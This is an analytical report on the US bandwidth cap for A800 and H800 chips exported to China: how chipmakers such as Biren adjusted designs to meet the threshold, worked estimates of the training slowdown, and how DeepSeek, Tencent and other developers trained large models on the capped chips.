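Biren, a Shanghai startup, had designed the BR100, a chip that joins two pieces of silicon in one package. By Biren's figures, it performs 2,048 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a computing score of about 16,400, slightly above the H100's. SemiAnalysis lists 512 GB/s across eight of Biren's own links, called BLink, and another 128 GB/s through CXL, a connection that uses the same wiring as PCIe. The total of 640 GB/s was above the threshold. Biren then reduced the number of BLinks to seven, which brought the total down to 576 GB/s, and changed the specifications on its website.

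Biren had concluded that the rule did not cover its chips, but Bloomberg's *TSMC Suspends Work for Chinese Chip Startup Amid US Curbs* (2022) reported in late October that TSMC had suspended production of them until it decided whether they met the threshold. Bloomberg's source, an unnamed person familiar with the matter, linked the suspension to public information that Biren's products outperformed the A100.

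Its caution was reasonable, because BIS had not made clear whether the connection between the BR100's two halves, which exchange data at 896 GB/s inside the package, counted toward the 600 GB/s threshold. If it did, the chip would still be far above the threshold with one BLink removed; if it did not, the revised BR100 was outside the entry. An unnamed senior Biren engineer similarly told the Financial Times that "there are several ways in which [this transfer rate] can be calculated," according to TechNode's *Alibaba and Biren slow chip performance to bypass US sanctions* (2022).

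Biren's smaller chip, the BR104, contains one of the BR100's two pieces of silicon. Its computing score of about 8,200 is above the computing threshold, but its external links carry 384 GB/s, well below the bandwidth threshold. SemiAnalysis wanted the government to restrict this chip as well, arguing that Chinese packaging companies could take BR104s apart and assemble the silicon into BR100s, using the fast internal connection that Biren had left inactive.

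Alibaba's case is less well documented. Sources told the Financial Times that T-Head, the company's chip unit, was studying how to alter a new AI chip designed for TSMC's 5-nanometre process. They expected the work to take months and cost more than $10 million. T-Head said only that its core products were for Alibaba's own use and complied with all regulations. The estimate suggests that T-Head would change the design itself, which takes much longer than switching off links on a finished chip.

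Biren's redesign gave it little protection. In October 2023 the US government put Biren and another Chinese GPU designer, Moore Threads, on the Entity List (Tom's Hardware, *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China*). BIS rarely grants licences to supply companies on that list.

### Orders, prices and revenue

Nvidia had warned that the restrictions could lose it about $400 million in sales in China in a single quarter. When it reported that quarter's results in November 2022, it told investors that sales of alternative products in China had largely offset the effect of the restrictions.

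When Nvidia announced the H800 in March 2023, it said that the cloud computing divisions of China's largest internet companies, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, were already using it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters that young Chinese companies building large language models could rely on these three for computing power, Nellis and Lee reported.

China provided about a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre business before the controls, according to Fortune (2024), and that share changed little while the A800 and H800 were on sale. In November 2023 Nvidia told investors that China and the other places affected by the revised rule had supplied about 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue over the previous few quarters. Worldwide demand for AI chips had greatly increased that revenue, which reached $14.5 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2023. At 20 to 25 percent,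 the affected markets would have supplied about $3 billion to $3.6 billion of it, several times the loss Nvidia had warned of a year earlier. This sum includes other chips and network equipment as well as the A800 and H800.

Nvidia does not publish prices for its data-centre chips, but one set of orders suggests that the A800 sold for around $10,000. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered about 100,000 A800s for roughly $1 billion, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion worth of Nvidia's chips for 2024. Most of these chips had not arrived when the US government announced the revised rule in October, according to Today in the Markets.

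## How much does training slow down when chip-to-chip links are capped?

The A800 and H800 compute as fast as the A100 and H100 they replaced, so training slows down only when a chip has to wait for data from another chip. The length of the wait depends on how engineers divide the model among the chips and how well their software overlaps communication with computation. In a simple calculation for a large model of ordinary design, the H800 is about 20 percent slower than the H100 if communication and computation never overlap, and just as fast if they overlap completely.

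### Four ways to divide the work

Developers of large models combine four methods, known as forms of parallelism.

| Form | What it divides | What chips exchange | How often | Usual path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The training text | Corrections to the parameters | Once per step | Scale-out network |
| Tensor | The arithmetic inside each layer | Partial results | Several times per layer | NVLink |
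| Pipeline | The sequence of layers | Results of one group of layers | At each boundary between groups | Scale-out network |
| Expert | The experts in each layer | Each token's data, out and back | In every layer that has experts | Both |

Under data parallelism, the chips average the corrections, or gradients, from all copies of the model. The amount of data they exchange depends on the number of parameters, not the amount of text, so a larger batch of text requires more computing but the same communication.

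Tensor parallelism is much more demanding. Most of the work in a layer is multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. Each chip stores part of every matrix and computes part of every result, then the chips exchange and combine these parts. *KernelSight-LM* (2026), which describes a simulator for language models in use, counts two exchanges per layer. Training also works backwards through the layers to find the gradients, which adds two more per layer, so a model with 80 layers needs 320 exchanges for each batch. The next calculation usually has to wait for the exchange to finish, so engineers put tensor parallelism on their fastest links. *RailX* (2025), which proposes a new network design, describes this arrangement as typical.

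In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips handles a run of consecutive layers, like a station on an assembly line. A group sends data only when it passes its results to the next group, so the traffic is light, but some groups are idle at the start and end of each batch.

Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3. Its traffic often crosses between servers and can be heavy. For DeepSeek-V3, it would have added about as much time as the computing itself if engineers had not run the two at the same time, according to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

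### What one exchange costs

Data and tensor parallelism both rely on all-reduce, an operation that adds up numbers from several chips and gives every chip the total. The common method, which *The Life of a Token* (2026) explains, arranges the chips in a ring and works in two phases. This wastes less bandwidth than having each chip send its whole message to all the others.

With N chips, each chip splits its message into N equal pieces. In the first phase, the pieces travel round the ring, and each chip adds its own numbers to a piece before passing it on. After N − 1 transfers, every chip holds the finished total for one piece. In the second phase, the chips pass the finished pieces round the ring, which takes another N − 1 transfers. Each transfer carries 1/N of the message, so each chip sends

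2 × (N − 1) / N × message size.

With eight chips and a message of 1 gigabyte (GB), each chip sends 1.75 GB. The transfer time is this amount divided by the link's one-way bandwidth. The one-way rate applies because each chip sends to one neighbour while it receives from the other.

| Link | One-way bandwidth (GB/s) | Time for the exchange (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 NVLink | 450 | 3.9 |
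| A100 NVLink | 300 | 5.8 |
| A800 or H800 NVLink | 200 | 8.8 |
| 400-gigabit network card | 50 | 35 |

The H800 takes 2.25 times as long as the H100, and the A800 takes 1.5 times as long as the A100.

These times assume that the links run at full speed. But every exchange also has a fixed startup time, which *KernelSight-LM* adds to the formula, and small messages don't reach the link's full bandwidth. *Dion3* (2026) reports a four-H100 test of a related exchange, in which every chip sends different data to each of the others. Messages of 256 kilobytes per link reached only about 10 percent of peak bandwidth, and reaching 80 to 90 percent required messages of 16 to 32 megabytes. A bandwidth cap slows small messages less, because most of their transfer time is startup delay, which the cap does not affect.

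### From one exchange to a whole training step

Suppose first that chips never compute and communicate at the same time. The length of a step is then

T = C + L + W,

where C is the computing time, L the time spent on NVLink traffic and W the time spent on the scale-out network. Replacing H100s with H800s multiplies L by 2.25 and leaves C and W unchanged. The step becomes longer by 1.25 times the share that L had in the original step. For A800s in place of A100s, the factor is 0.5.

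| NVLink's share of the original step | Extra time, H800 instead of H100 | Extra time, A800 instead of A100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 5% |
| 20% | 25% | 10% |
| 40% | 50% | 20% |
| 80% | 100% | 40% |

More than doubling the communication time therefore adds little to a step in which NVLink traffic was a small part to begin with.

If the software overlaps everything perfectly, T is the largest of C, L and W. *mKernel* (2026) gives a similar formula for programs that compute and communicate together, with added terms for starting, finishing and synchronising the work. If computing takes longer than the network traffic, an H800 matches an H100 until L exceeds 44 percent of C, with both measured on the H100. Above that level the link becomes the bottleneck, and if L were 60 percent of C, the H800 would take 35 percent longer.

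### A worked case with 72 billion parameters

The share of training time taken up by NVLink traffic can be estimated for a particular model, such as one with 72 billion parameters and 80 layers that represents each token as 8,192 numbers. The model is dense, meaning that every token uses all the parameters. Tensor parallelism splits each layer across eight chips in one server.

At 16 bits per number, one token's data take up about 16 kilobytes. Each chip sends 1.75 times that amount in an all-reduce, and each of the 80 layers requires four all-reduces. Each chip therefore sends about 9.2 megabytes per token, which takes 20 microseconds at 450 GB/s and 46 microseconds at 200 GB/s.

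Zhao and colleagues put the training computation for a dense model of this size at 394 billion operations per token, or about 49 billion for each of the eight chips. If the chips reach half their peak 16-bit speed while computing, the computation takes 100 microseconds per token. If communication does not overlap with computation, each token takes 120 microseconds on H100s and 146 on H800s, or 21 percent longer.

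The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In the table, each row changes one of them.

| Case | H100 (microseconds per token) | H800 (microseconds per token) | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 120 | 146 | 21% |
| Software hides half the NVLink time | 110 | 123 | 12% |
| Software hides all of it | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| Links reach only 80 percent of peak speed | 125 | 157 | 25% |
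| Chips compute at 8 bits, twice as fast, but send 16-bit data | 70 | 96 | 36% |
| Four chips share each layer instead of eight | 217 | 239 | 10% |

The cap slows training more when the chips compute faster, because they spend a larger share of their time waiting. Narrowing the model has a similar effect, because halving the number of values per token cuts the computation in each layer to a quarter but the messages only to half. If eight chips still shared each layer, the penalty would again be about 36 percent, though a smaller model seldom needs so many.

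Engineers can also split each layer across groups of four chips instead of eight. Each chip then does twice as much computing per token, but the same cluster contains twice as many groups. H800s in groups of four would process about as many tokens per second as H100s in groups of eight. Each chip has to hold twice as much of every layer, though, so engineers may need more pipeline stages to make room in memory.

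The A800 loses much less. On the same assumptions, an A100 needs 346 microseconds per token and an A800 needs 362, a difference of 4 percent. The A100 computes more slowly than the H100, so its links have more time to transfer data. Without any overlap, the H800 would train this model 2.4 times as fast as the A100, which the rule kept out of China.

### How software hides the traffic

The most important unknown in these figures is how much communication overlaps with calculation. Overlap is difficult in tensor parallelism because each exchange depends on the calculation just before it. *FLUX* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method from the Chinese company ByteDance and Peking University that splits each matrix multiplication into small tiles. A chip sends each tile as soon as it is ready, and the receiving chip can work on the tiles that have arrived while it waits for the rest.

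The tests used A100s and H800s, in servers with NVLink and in servers with only PCIe. The method hid up to 96 percent of the communication time by overlapping it with computation. On clusters of 128 GPUs, with eight-way tensor parallelism, eight pipeline stages and two copies of the model, training ran up to 1.24 times as fast as it did without overlap in Megatron-LM, a widely used training program. In the best case, at least 19 percent of the original training time was avoidable.

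Those are the best results, but Chang and colleagues found that an earlier overlap method was sometimes slower than no overlap at all. The method split the work into a series of smaller multiplications, which left parts of the chip idle.

Engineers have made similar progress with expert parallelism. *Comet* (2025) reports that its software hid an average of 86.5 percent of the communication time in a mixture-of-experts layer, compared with 29.2 and 68.6 percent for two earlier systems. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that, in a benchmark on DeepSeek-V3, overlap cut the time chips spent waiting for expert traffic to less than 5 percent of each training step, down from 30 to 40 percent.

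Overlap itself slows computing, because part of the chip must handle the traffic. An H800 has 132 streaming multiprocessors, the units that do its computing. If software sets aside 20 of them for communication, computing takes 132/112 times as long by *mKernel*'s formula, or 18 percent longer. The *Megatron Core* benchmark found that matrix multiplication lost about 20 percent of its efficiency with 20 units set aside. But H100s must handle the same traffic, so only part of this slowdown, if any, comes from the cap.

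### Why clusters remained largely intact

The threshold applied to the links of a single chip. It did not limit how many chips a buyer could connect, how fast they computed or how much memory they had. If Nvidia had halved the H800's memory instead of slowing its links, engineers would have had to divide each model among more chips, which would have increased the communication between them.

The rule also did not slow the scale-out network between servers, which was already slower than the capped NVLink. *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025) explains that when an all-reduce follows a single ring through many servers, the links between servers account for most of the time. For a ring of 64 chips and a 1 GB message, the all-reduce takes about 39 milliseconds with either capped or uncapped NVLink.

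The same is true when data parallelism connects servers that each hold one copy of the model. Suppose 1,024 chips train 128 copies of the 72-billion-parameter model, with a batch of 4 million tokens. Each copy processes about 31,000 tokens, which takes 3.1 seconds of computing. Each chip holds one-eighth of the parameters, and their gradients fill 18 GB at 16 bits. The chip averages them only with the 127 chips in other servers that hold the same eighth. This takes about 0.7 seconds over the network cards, whether the chips are H100s or H800s, and software can do much of it during the backward pass.

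NVLink can still become the bottleneck when the chips within a server also have to average gradients with one another, even though each network card is slower. Engineers often do this all-reduce in stages. The chips combine data within each server, exchange the results with other servers, and then share the totals within the server. With a 1 GB message and eight servers of eight chips, the NVLink stages take 3.9 milliseconds on H100s and 8.8 on H800s. The network stage takes only 4.4 milliseconds on both, because each of a server's eight network cards carries an eighth of the data. The whole exchange takes 8.3 milliseconds on H100s and 13.1 on H800s. This usually has a modest effect on training, however, because the exchange happens only once per step.

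A buyer could also make up for lost speed with more chips. Offsetting a 21 percent penalty would take about a fifth more H800s, or somewhat more, because when the same batch is divided among more copies of the model, each copy does less computing between exchanges. The extra chips raised the cost of training but did not make any particular model impossible to train.

### The estimates of 2023

The best-known estimate comes from a May 2023 Reuters report, in which industry experts said the H800 would probably take 10 to 30 percent longer on some AI tasks and could double some costs.

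The 10 to 30 percent range matches an estimate by Naveen Rao, then chief executive of MosaicML, a startup that helped companies train models on limited hardware. In the calculation without overlap, this range corresponds to H100s that spend between 8 and 24 percent of each step on NVLink traffic. The 72-billion-parameter example, at 17 percent, lies near the middle. Rao also expected developers to work around the limit in software, and did not think the limit would be a barrier for about ten years.

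The claim about doubled costs has much less support. It seems to come from an unnamed industry source, who illustrated what companies could afford by saying that if a chip took twice as long to finish a job, a company would have to spend $20 million instead of $10 million. For an H800 to take twice as long as an H100 because of its links alone, the H100 would have to spend 80 percent of its time on NVLink traffic, and engineers would normally rearrange such a job.

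Neither figure came from a test, and Nvidia had not yet begun to ship the H800 in large numbers. There appears to be no published comparison of the same model running with the same software on otherwise identical H100 and H800 clusters. The tests by Chang and colleagues used A100s and H800s, which differ in computing speed as well as in NVLink bandwidth.

Reuters reported Tencent's estimate that H800 systems would cut the training time of its largest model from 11 days to four, a 2.75-fold speedup. The article did not identify the older chips used for comparison. If they were A100s or A800s, Tencent expected to get most of the H800's roughly threefold advantage in computing speed despite the cap on chip-to-chip bandwidth.

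Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, argued that the gap would "grow quickly over time" as training requirements increased. Arithmetic supports a version of this argument, in which a fixed limit becomes more severe as chips improve. The B200, a successor to the H100, has 1,800 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). A version limited to 400 GB/s would need 4.5 times as long for the same exchange. If NVLink traffic took up 10 percent of a step on the full chip, the step would take 35 percent longer on the limited one without overlap, compared with 12.5 percent longer for the H800. Cade Daniel, a software engineer at the startup Anyscale, pointed to an opposing trend, in which developers were trying to make models smaller so that they would need fewer chips and less communication.

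### Training with very little communication

Some researchers have studied how slow the connections can be before training stops working. Their best-known method is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains and extends the method.

In DiLoCo, each group of chips, called a learner, trains its own copy of the model independently for a set number of steps, instead of averaging gradients with the other learners after every step. It then calculates how much its parameters have changed. The system averages these changes across all learners and applies the average as one large correction to a shared model, from which every learner starts the next round. The system uses momentum, which carries over part of the previous corrections, because this gives a much better model than simply averaging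 the parameters.

If learners synchronise every 100 steps, total traffic falls by a factor of 100. But all the data still have to move at once, so the peak demand on the network is as high as before. A 2025 successor, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the parameters into fragments and synchronises them at different times while training continues.

Decoupled DiLoCo, from April 2026, also lets learners train without waiting for one another. In a test that trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, eight learners needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism. The model averaged 69.8 on a set of text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for the ordinary method. The two methods gave similar results for dense models of up to 9 billion parameters.

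*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens over the public internet. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, and each was expected to have at least eight B200s. They computed for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, then communicated for an average of 70 seconds, so the chips were busy about 94.5 percent of the time. An earlier internet run, INTELLECT-1, reached about 82 percent with a 10-billion-parameter model.

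The participants used SparseLoCo, a method introduced in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) that combines infrequent communication with heavy compression. Each participant sent only the 64 largest values from every block of 4,096. Each value sent took 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position, so a block took 896 bits instead of 131,072 at full 32-bit precision, a 146-fold reduction. Participants kept a record of what they left out and added it to later updates.

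The 70 seconds that Lidin and colleagues report for the whole exchange are hard to reconcile with the limit of 110 megabits per second that they assume for each participant. At this compression, an update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 GB, which would take more than two minutes to upload at that speed. Some connections were probably faster, or some of the transfer took place while the chips were computing. Either way, the links were far slower than those in a data centre.

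The finished model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6. The finished model did worse than LLaMA-2-70B on some other tests, including HellaSwag (80.6 against 84.3), in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text. Differences in the training data make it difficult to isolate the effect of the slow links.

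The method has not yet been used at the scale of leading models. Training Covenant-72B took roughly an eighth of the computation that DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3 in 2024. Learners that synchronise less often can also drift too far apart, and *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) warns that failed synchronisations can make training unstable. When Douillard, Rush and colleagues mixed faster and slower chips, the model's average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7 if the system merged updates without waiting for slower learners. A short waiting period brought the score back up to 37.0.

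DiLoCo reduces the need for a fast scale-out network, which the 2022 threshold did not restrict, but it does not reduce traffic on the fastest links, the NVLink connections inside each server. In the Covenant-72B run, each participant divided the model among the GPUs in its own server, and those GPUs still had to exchange data at every step.

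## What did Chinese developers achieve with the slowed chips?

The best-documented case is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained on 2,048 H800s in under two months and released in December 2024. In the company's own tests, described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the model beat other open-source models and roughly matched the leading closed models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though it trailed both on English factual knowledge. Other Chinese developers have also trained large models on A800s and H800s, and two released such models as recently as January and February 2026.

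### What the DeepSeek-V3 run took

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training, on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, which shapes the model's answers | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek estimated the dollar figures by multiplying the hours by an assumed rental price. It stated that the total excludes earlier research and trial runs on the model's architecture, algorithms and data. The calculation also excludes salaries. Post-training drew on R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, but the table doesn't include the computing used to create R1.

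The chip-hour total agrees with other figures that DeepSeek published later. Zhao and colleagues report that the cluster processed about 273 billion tokens a day. At that rate, its 2,048 chips would take 54 days to process 14.8 trillion tokens, using about 2.66 million chip-hours. At 250 billion operations per token, each chip averaged 385 trillion operations per second, or 39 percent of its 16-bit peak. DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic at 8 bits, where the H800's peak is twice as high, so the chips were further from their theoretical limit than the 39 percent suggests.

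### How DeepSeek arranged the work

DeepSeek trained without tensor parallelism, the method that splits each layer across several chips and puts the most traffic on NVLink. Zhao and colleagues attribute this choice to the H800's limited NVLink bandwidth. Training this way required more memory on each chip, which had to hold complete layers apart from the experts. Engineers made room by recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them, keeping others at 8 bits, and moving a running average of the parameters to the memory of the server's main processor. They divided the model's 61 layers into 16 pipeline stages and spread the 256 experts in each layer over 64 chips in eight servers, four experts to a chip. DeepSeek later used four-way tensor parallelism to run the finished model for users.

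DeepSeek used a schedule called DualPipe to overlap the heavy expert traffic between servers with computing. DualPipe pairs two batches of text, one moving forward through the model and one moving backward. Each batch alternates between computing and communicating, because the chip relates the tokens to one another, sends them to their experts, runs the experts, and collects the results. DualPipe staggers the two batches so that the chip computes on one while the other's data is in transit.

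The schedule also feeds batches into the pipeline from both ends, which shortens the idle periods when the pipeline fills and empties. In a standard schedule with P stages, each chip is idle for

(P − 1) × (F + B),

where F and B are the times a batch needs for its forward and backward pass through one stage. With DualPipe, the idle time is

(P/2 − 1) × (O + B − 3W),

where O is the time for an overlapping forward and backward pair and W is the part of the backward pass that calculates the corrections to the parameters. With 16 stages, the first factor falls from 15 to 7. The chips were still idle for about 2.1 seconds of each 19.9-second training step, and every chip had to hold two copies of its share of the parameters.

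DeepSeek then limited each token to experts in at most four servers. The model sends each token to eight of a layer's 256 experts, plus one that all tokens share. If those eight experts were spread randomly across the eight servers, they would occupy 5.3 servers on average. The token crosses the network once for each server, and NVLink then carries copies to the right chips inside that server.

DeepSeek achieved 160 GB/s over NVLink, 3.2 times the 50 GB/s of a network card, so NVLink could pass a token to an average of 3.2 experts in the time the card took to deliver it once. A token sent to four servers could therefore reach up to 13 experts with the same network traffic. DeepSeek-V3 uses only eight, so even the capped NVLink had capacity to spare for this work. Faster NVLink would have raised the limit of 13 experts but would not have sped up the network cards.

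Ordinary communication software could not manage this two-stage route efficiently, so DeepSeek wrote its own. The software divides 20 of each chip's streaming multiprocessors, its computing units, into ten channels. Within each channel, separate groups of threads send data over InfiniBand, forward arriving data to NVLink, and receive data from NVLink. The software shifts threads between these jobs as the load changes. The engineers wrote parts of it in PTX, Nvidia's low-level instruction language, to keep the traffic from crowding other data out of the chip's cache.

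They also compressed the data. Tokens travel to the experts at 8 bits per number, which halves that part of the traffic, and the results return at 16 bits to preserve accuracy. Zhao and colleagues tested their own 8-bit format for the returning results. It preserved accuracy better than the standard 8-bit formats, but encoding and decoding could add 50 to 100 percent overhead, so DeepSeek did not adopt it.

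DeepSeek gave each server eight 400-gigabit network cards, one per chip, which Zhao and colleagues describe as compensation for the slower NVLink. Nvidia's own H100 servers also have eight such cards for traffic between chips, so DeepSeek's network only matched the standard of an unrestricted cluster. The wiring was unusual because DeepSeek built eight parallel networks and connected each chip in a server to a different one. With two layers of switches, this layout can serve 16,384 chips at about $4,400 per connection, compared with $7,500 for a conventional three-layer network. Training ran at the same speed as on a more conventional layout.

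### The price DeepSeek still paid

DeepSeek used 20 of the H800's 132 streaming multiprocessors, or 15 percent, for communication. These multiprocessors forward data between InfiniBand and NVLink, copy it in and out of buffers, add up the experts' results and convert numbers between formats. Meanwhile their tensor cores, the fastest part of the chip, are idle. DeepSeek asked chipmakers to build separate hardware for these jobs.

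H100s would have had much of the same overhead. When the model answers users, DeepSeek has the network cards handle the transfers, which frees the multiprocessors for computing. The overhead therefore also depends on the software and the task.

Comparing the H800 with an H100 that has the same network cards gives a rough idea of which choices the cap explains.

| DeepSeek's choice | Main reason | Would H100s have changed it? |
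|---|---|---|
| No tensor parallelism in training | Slow NVLink | Quite possibly |
| DualPipe | Expert traffic between servers | Probably not |
| At most four servers per token | Network cards slower than NVLink | No. The gap would have been 9 to 1 instead of 4 to 1 |
| Custom communication software | Joining two networks with few multiprocessors | Probably not |
| 8-bit data on the way to the experts | Expert traffic between servers | Probably not |

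### Tencent's four-day estimate

Tencent published the first prominent performance figures for an H800 cluster, which it announced on 14 April 2023, about three weeks after Nvidia announced the chip. According to company figures in Jiemian's *Tencent launches new HCC*, Tencent had trained its first trillion-parameter model in October 2022 and had cut the training time on the same data from 50 days to 11. It expected the new cluster to reduce the time to four days, an estimate that Reuters later reported.

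The four-day figure was a projection, and Tencent compared the new cluster with its own previous one, not with H100s. A800 sales had barely begun in October 2022, so the older chips were probably A100s or an earlier model. The projection therefore shows how much a Chinese buyer gained by moving to the H800, but not how much the slower NVLink reduced performance.

The earlier improvement, from 50 days to 11, was a 4.5-fold gain, compared with 2.75-fold for the new cluster. Tencent credited the earlier gain to its training software, AngelPTM, according to uSMART's *面向大模型訓練,騰訊發佈超強算力集羣,性能提升三倍!*.

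Tencent also invested in the scale-out network, which the 2022 threshold did not restrict. Its servers could exchange 3.2 terabits per second, the equivalent of eight 400-gigabit cards. According to TechNode (2023), Tencent said its own network design, Xingmai, raised GPU utilisation by 40 percent and cut training costs by 30 to 60 percent. For the second version, Tencent claimed a further 20 percent gain in training efficiency, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tencent boosts 100,000 GPU-capable AI clusters with network optimization*. If that figure holds, the gain is about as large as the penalty an H800 would incur on a large dense model without any overlap, though a better network could also have helped an H100 cluster.

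### Other training runs

At least one developer kept using tensor parallelism. The *Tele-FLM Technical Report* (2024) describes a 52-billion-parameter model that a Chinese team trained on 896 A800s. The team split each layer across four chips, which suits slow links better than splitting it across eight, and kept each group of four inside one server. It warned that excessive tensor parallelism could slow training.

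ByteDance's tests come closest to a measurement on dense models. Chang and colleagues achieved a 1.24-fold gain by overlapping communication with computation, but on A100 servers that had only PCIe. In servers with NVLink, the best gain over the same standard training program was 1.10-fold on H800s and 1.05-fold on A100s. This means at least 9 percent of the original training time was avoidable in the best H800 case, compared with about 5 percent on A100s. A larger gain on the H800 makes sense because it computes three times as fast as the A100 but has slower NVLink. The result suggests that Chinese engineers could recover a good part of the loss in software.

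Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, handled expert traffic differently from DeepSeek. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), quoted in Glenn K. Lockwood's *Kimi K2.5*, describes training on H800 clusters with eight 400-gigabit network cards per server. Moonshot used 16 pipeline stages but spread the experts over only 16 chips, or two servers, and overlapped their traffic with computation. It had decided against DualPipe for the model's predecessor because DualPipe keeps a second copy of the parameters, which takes up too much memory in a trillion-parameter model.

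*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports a run on 4,096 H800s, twice as many as DeepSeek used, with network cards half as fast as DeepSeek's. The developer, StepFun of Shanghai, spread the experts over eight chips, which fit inside one server. Averaging corrections between servers then became a bottleneck because it could saturate the network. StepFun ran the NVLink and network stages at the same time and placed the chips that exchange the most data close together, which shortened a training step by up to 5 percent. A better way of collecting the corrections saved about another 5 percent.

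| Model | Released | Chips | Parameters (used per token) | Division of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tele-FLM | April 2024 | 896 A800s | 52 billion (all) | 2 stages, each layer split across 4 chips |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 2,048 H800s | 671 billion (37 billion) | 16 stages, experts over 64 chips |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | H800s, number not published | 1.04 trillion (32 billion) | 16 stages, experts over 16 chips |
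| Step 3.5 Flash | February 2026 | 4,096 H800s | 196 billion (11 billion) | 8 stages, experts over 8 chips |

All three models in the table that were trained on H800s use a mixture-of-experts design, and their developers relied on pipeline and expert parallelism. The bandwidth cap may have influenced these choices, but mixture-of-experts models also need much less computing per token, which makes them attractive on any chip.

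The chips remain in use for research and cloud services. Tencent Cloud's *Release Notes* list new software support for A800 clusters in November 2025. *SMC-AI* (2026) used A800s, 32 H800s and Huawei's Ascend chips to simulate atoms. In October 2026, *RailWave* (2026) tested a new way of scheduling expert traffic on 32 H800s. It built on DeepEP, DeepSeek's publicly released communication software.

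### How much did the cap hurt?

Many people in the industry concluded early on that the cap had little effect. In a May 2023 Reuters story carried by Asia Financial, Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research in Shanghai, said Chinese AI companies saw the handicap as "relatively small and manageable". A chip executive who had talked with regulators told Reuters that the regulators wanted to avoid immediate disruption and weaken China's capability over time. By that account, the regulators intended the effect to be small in the first year.

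DeepSeek-V3 supports Chai's view on money and time. If the slower links made the run 20 percent longer, roughly the slowdown for a large dense model without overlap, H100s at the same rental price would have shortened the main training by about nine days and saved around $0.9 million in total. The actual slowdown was probably smaller, since the design puts so little load on NVLink.

The $5.6 million does not include salaries or the experiments that led to the final design. DeepSeek needed specialists who could write low-level communication software, and it designed the model's routing around the speeds of its links. A company without such a team would have lost more from the bandwidth cap, at least until others published their methods. Once DeepSeek released its communication library, DeepEP, other developers could use that work without having to develop it themselves.

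The more ambitious argument that the cap helped Chinese developers by forcing them to become efficient has some support. Zhao and colleagues present several design choices as responses to the H800's constraints. But DeepSeek would have had reason to make most of those choices with H100s too. The model's two main savings come from its fine-grained experts and its compressed memory of earlier text. Both came from its predecessor, DeepSeek-V2, and they reduce computing and memory use more than they reduce NVLink traffic.

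DeepSeek was also building economical clusters before the cap existed, so the cap may have encouraged this practice but did not start it. Zhao and colleagues place DeepSeek-V3 in the tradition of Fire-Flyer, a system that grew out of DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer. Fire-Flyer's engineers saved money by using about 10,000 A100 plug-in cards instead of the more expensive server modules. They accepted slow connections inside the server even though they could have bought fast ones at the time.

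None of these runs shows what the same team would have done with H100s. DeepSeek might have trained the same model slightly faster or used the extra bandwidth to train a different, better model.

### The number of chips

DeepSeek's statements suggest that chip supply was the larger problem. The company designed its network for up to 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that "due to policy and regulatory constraints" it installed just over 2,000. They do not name the constraints, which could include the end of H800 sales in late 2023, the separate control on supercomputers, or Chinese policy. In July 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on high-end chips.

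An eightfold difference in the number of chips matters far more than a 20 percent difference in their speed. The comparison is rough because 16,384 is the number of chips a network layout could connect, not the number DeepSeek tried to order.

Outsiders disagree about how many chips DeepSeek had and which types they were. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the American data company Scale AI, told CNBC in January 2025 that he understood DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, but gave no evidence. SemiAnalysis also estimated roughly 50,000 chips that month, but counted a mix of H800s, H100s and H20s. In June 2025 an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s despite the export controls. Nvidia replied that its review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

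The published training speed cannot show whether DeepSeek used H100s or H800s, because the two chips have the same peak rate for this kind of arithmetic. It does show that 2,048 H800s were enough for the final run. Any extra chips would have mattered most for the research and trial runs that DeepSeek left out of its $5.6 million cost figure. They would raise the cost of the whole project above that figure without contradicting DeepSeek's account of the final run.

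Tencent protected itself by buying early. In November 2023 it said that it had been the first company to order H800s and held one of the largest stocks of AI chips in China (Li, 2023, *Tencent Says It Has Enough Chips to Develop AI Model*). Its president, Martin Lau, expected the stock to last "at least a couple more generations" of its Hunyuan model (Fortune, 2023). He also said that Tencent would have to use its chips more efficiently and look for Chinese suppliers.

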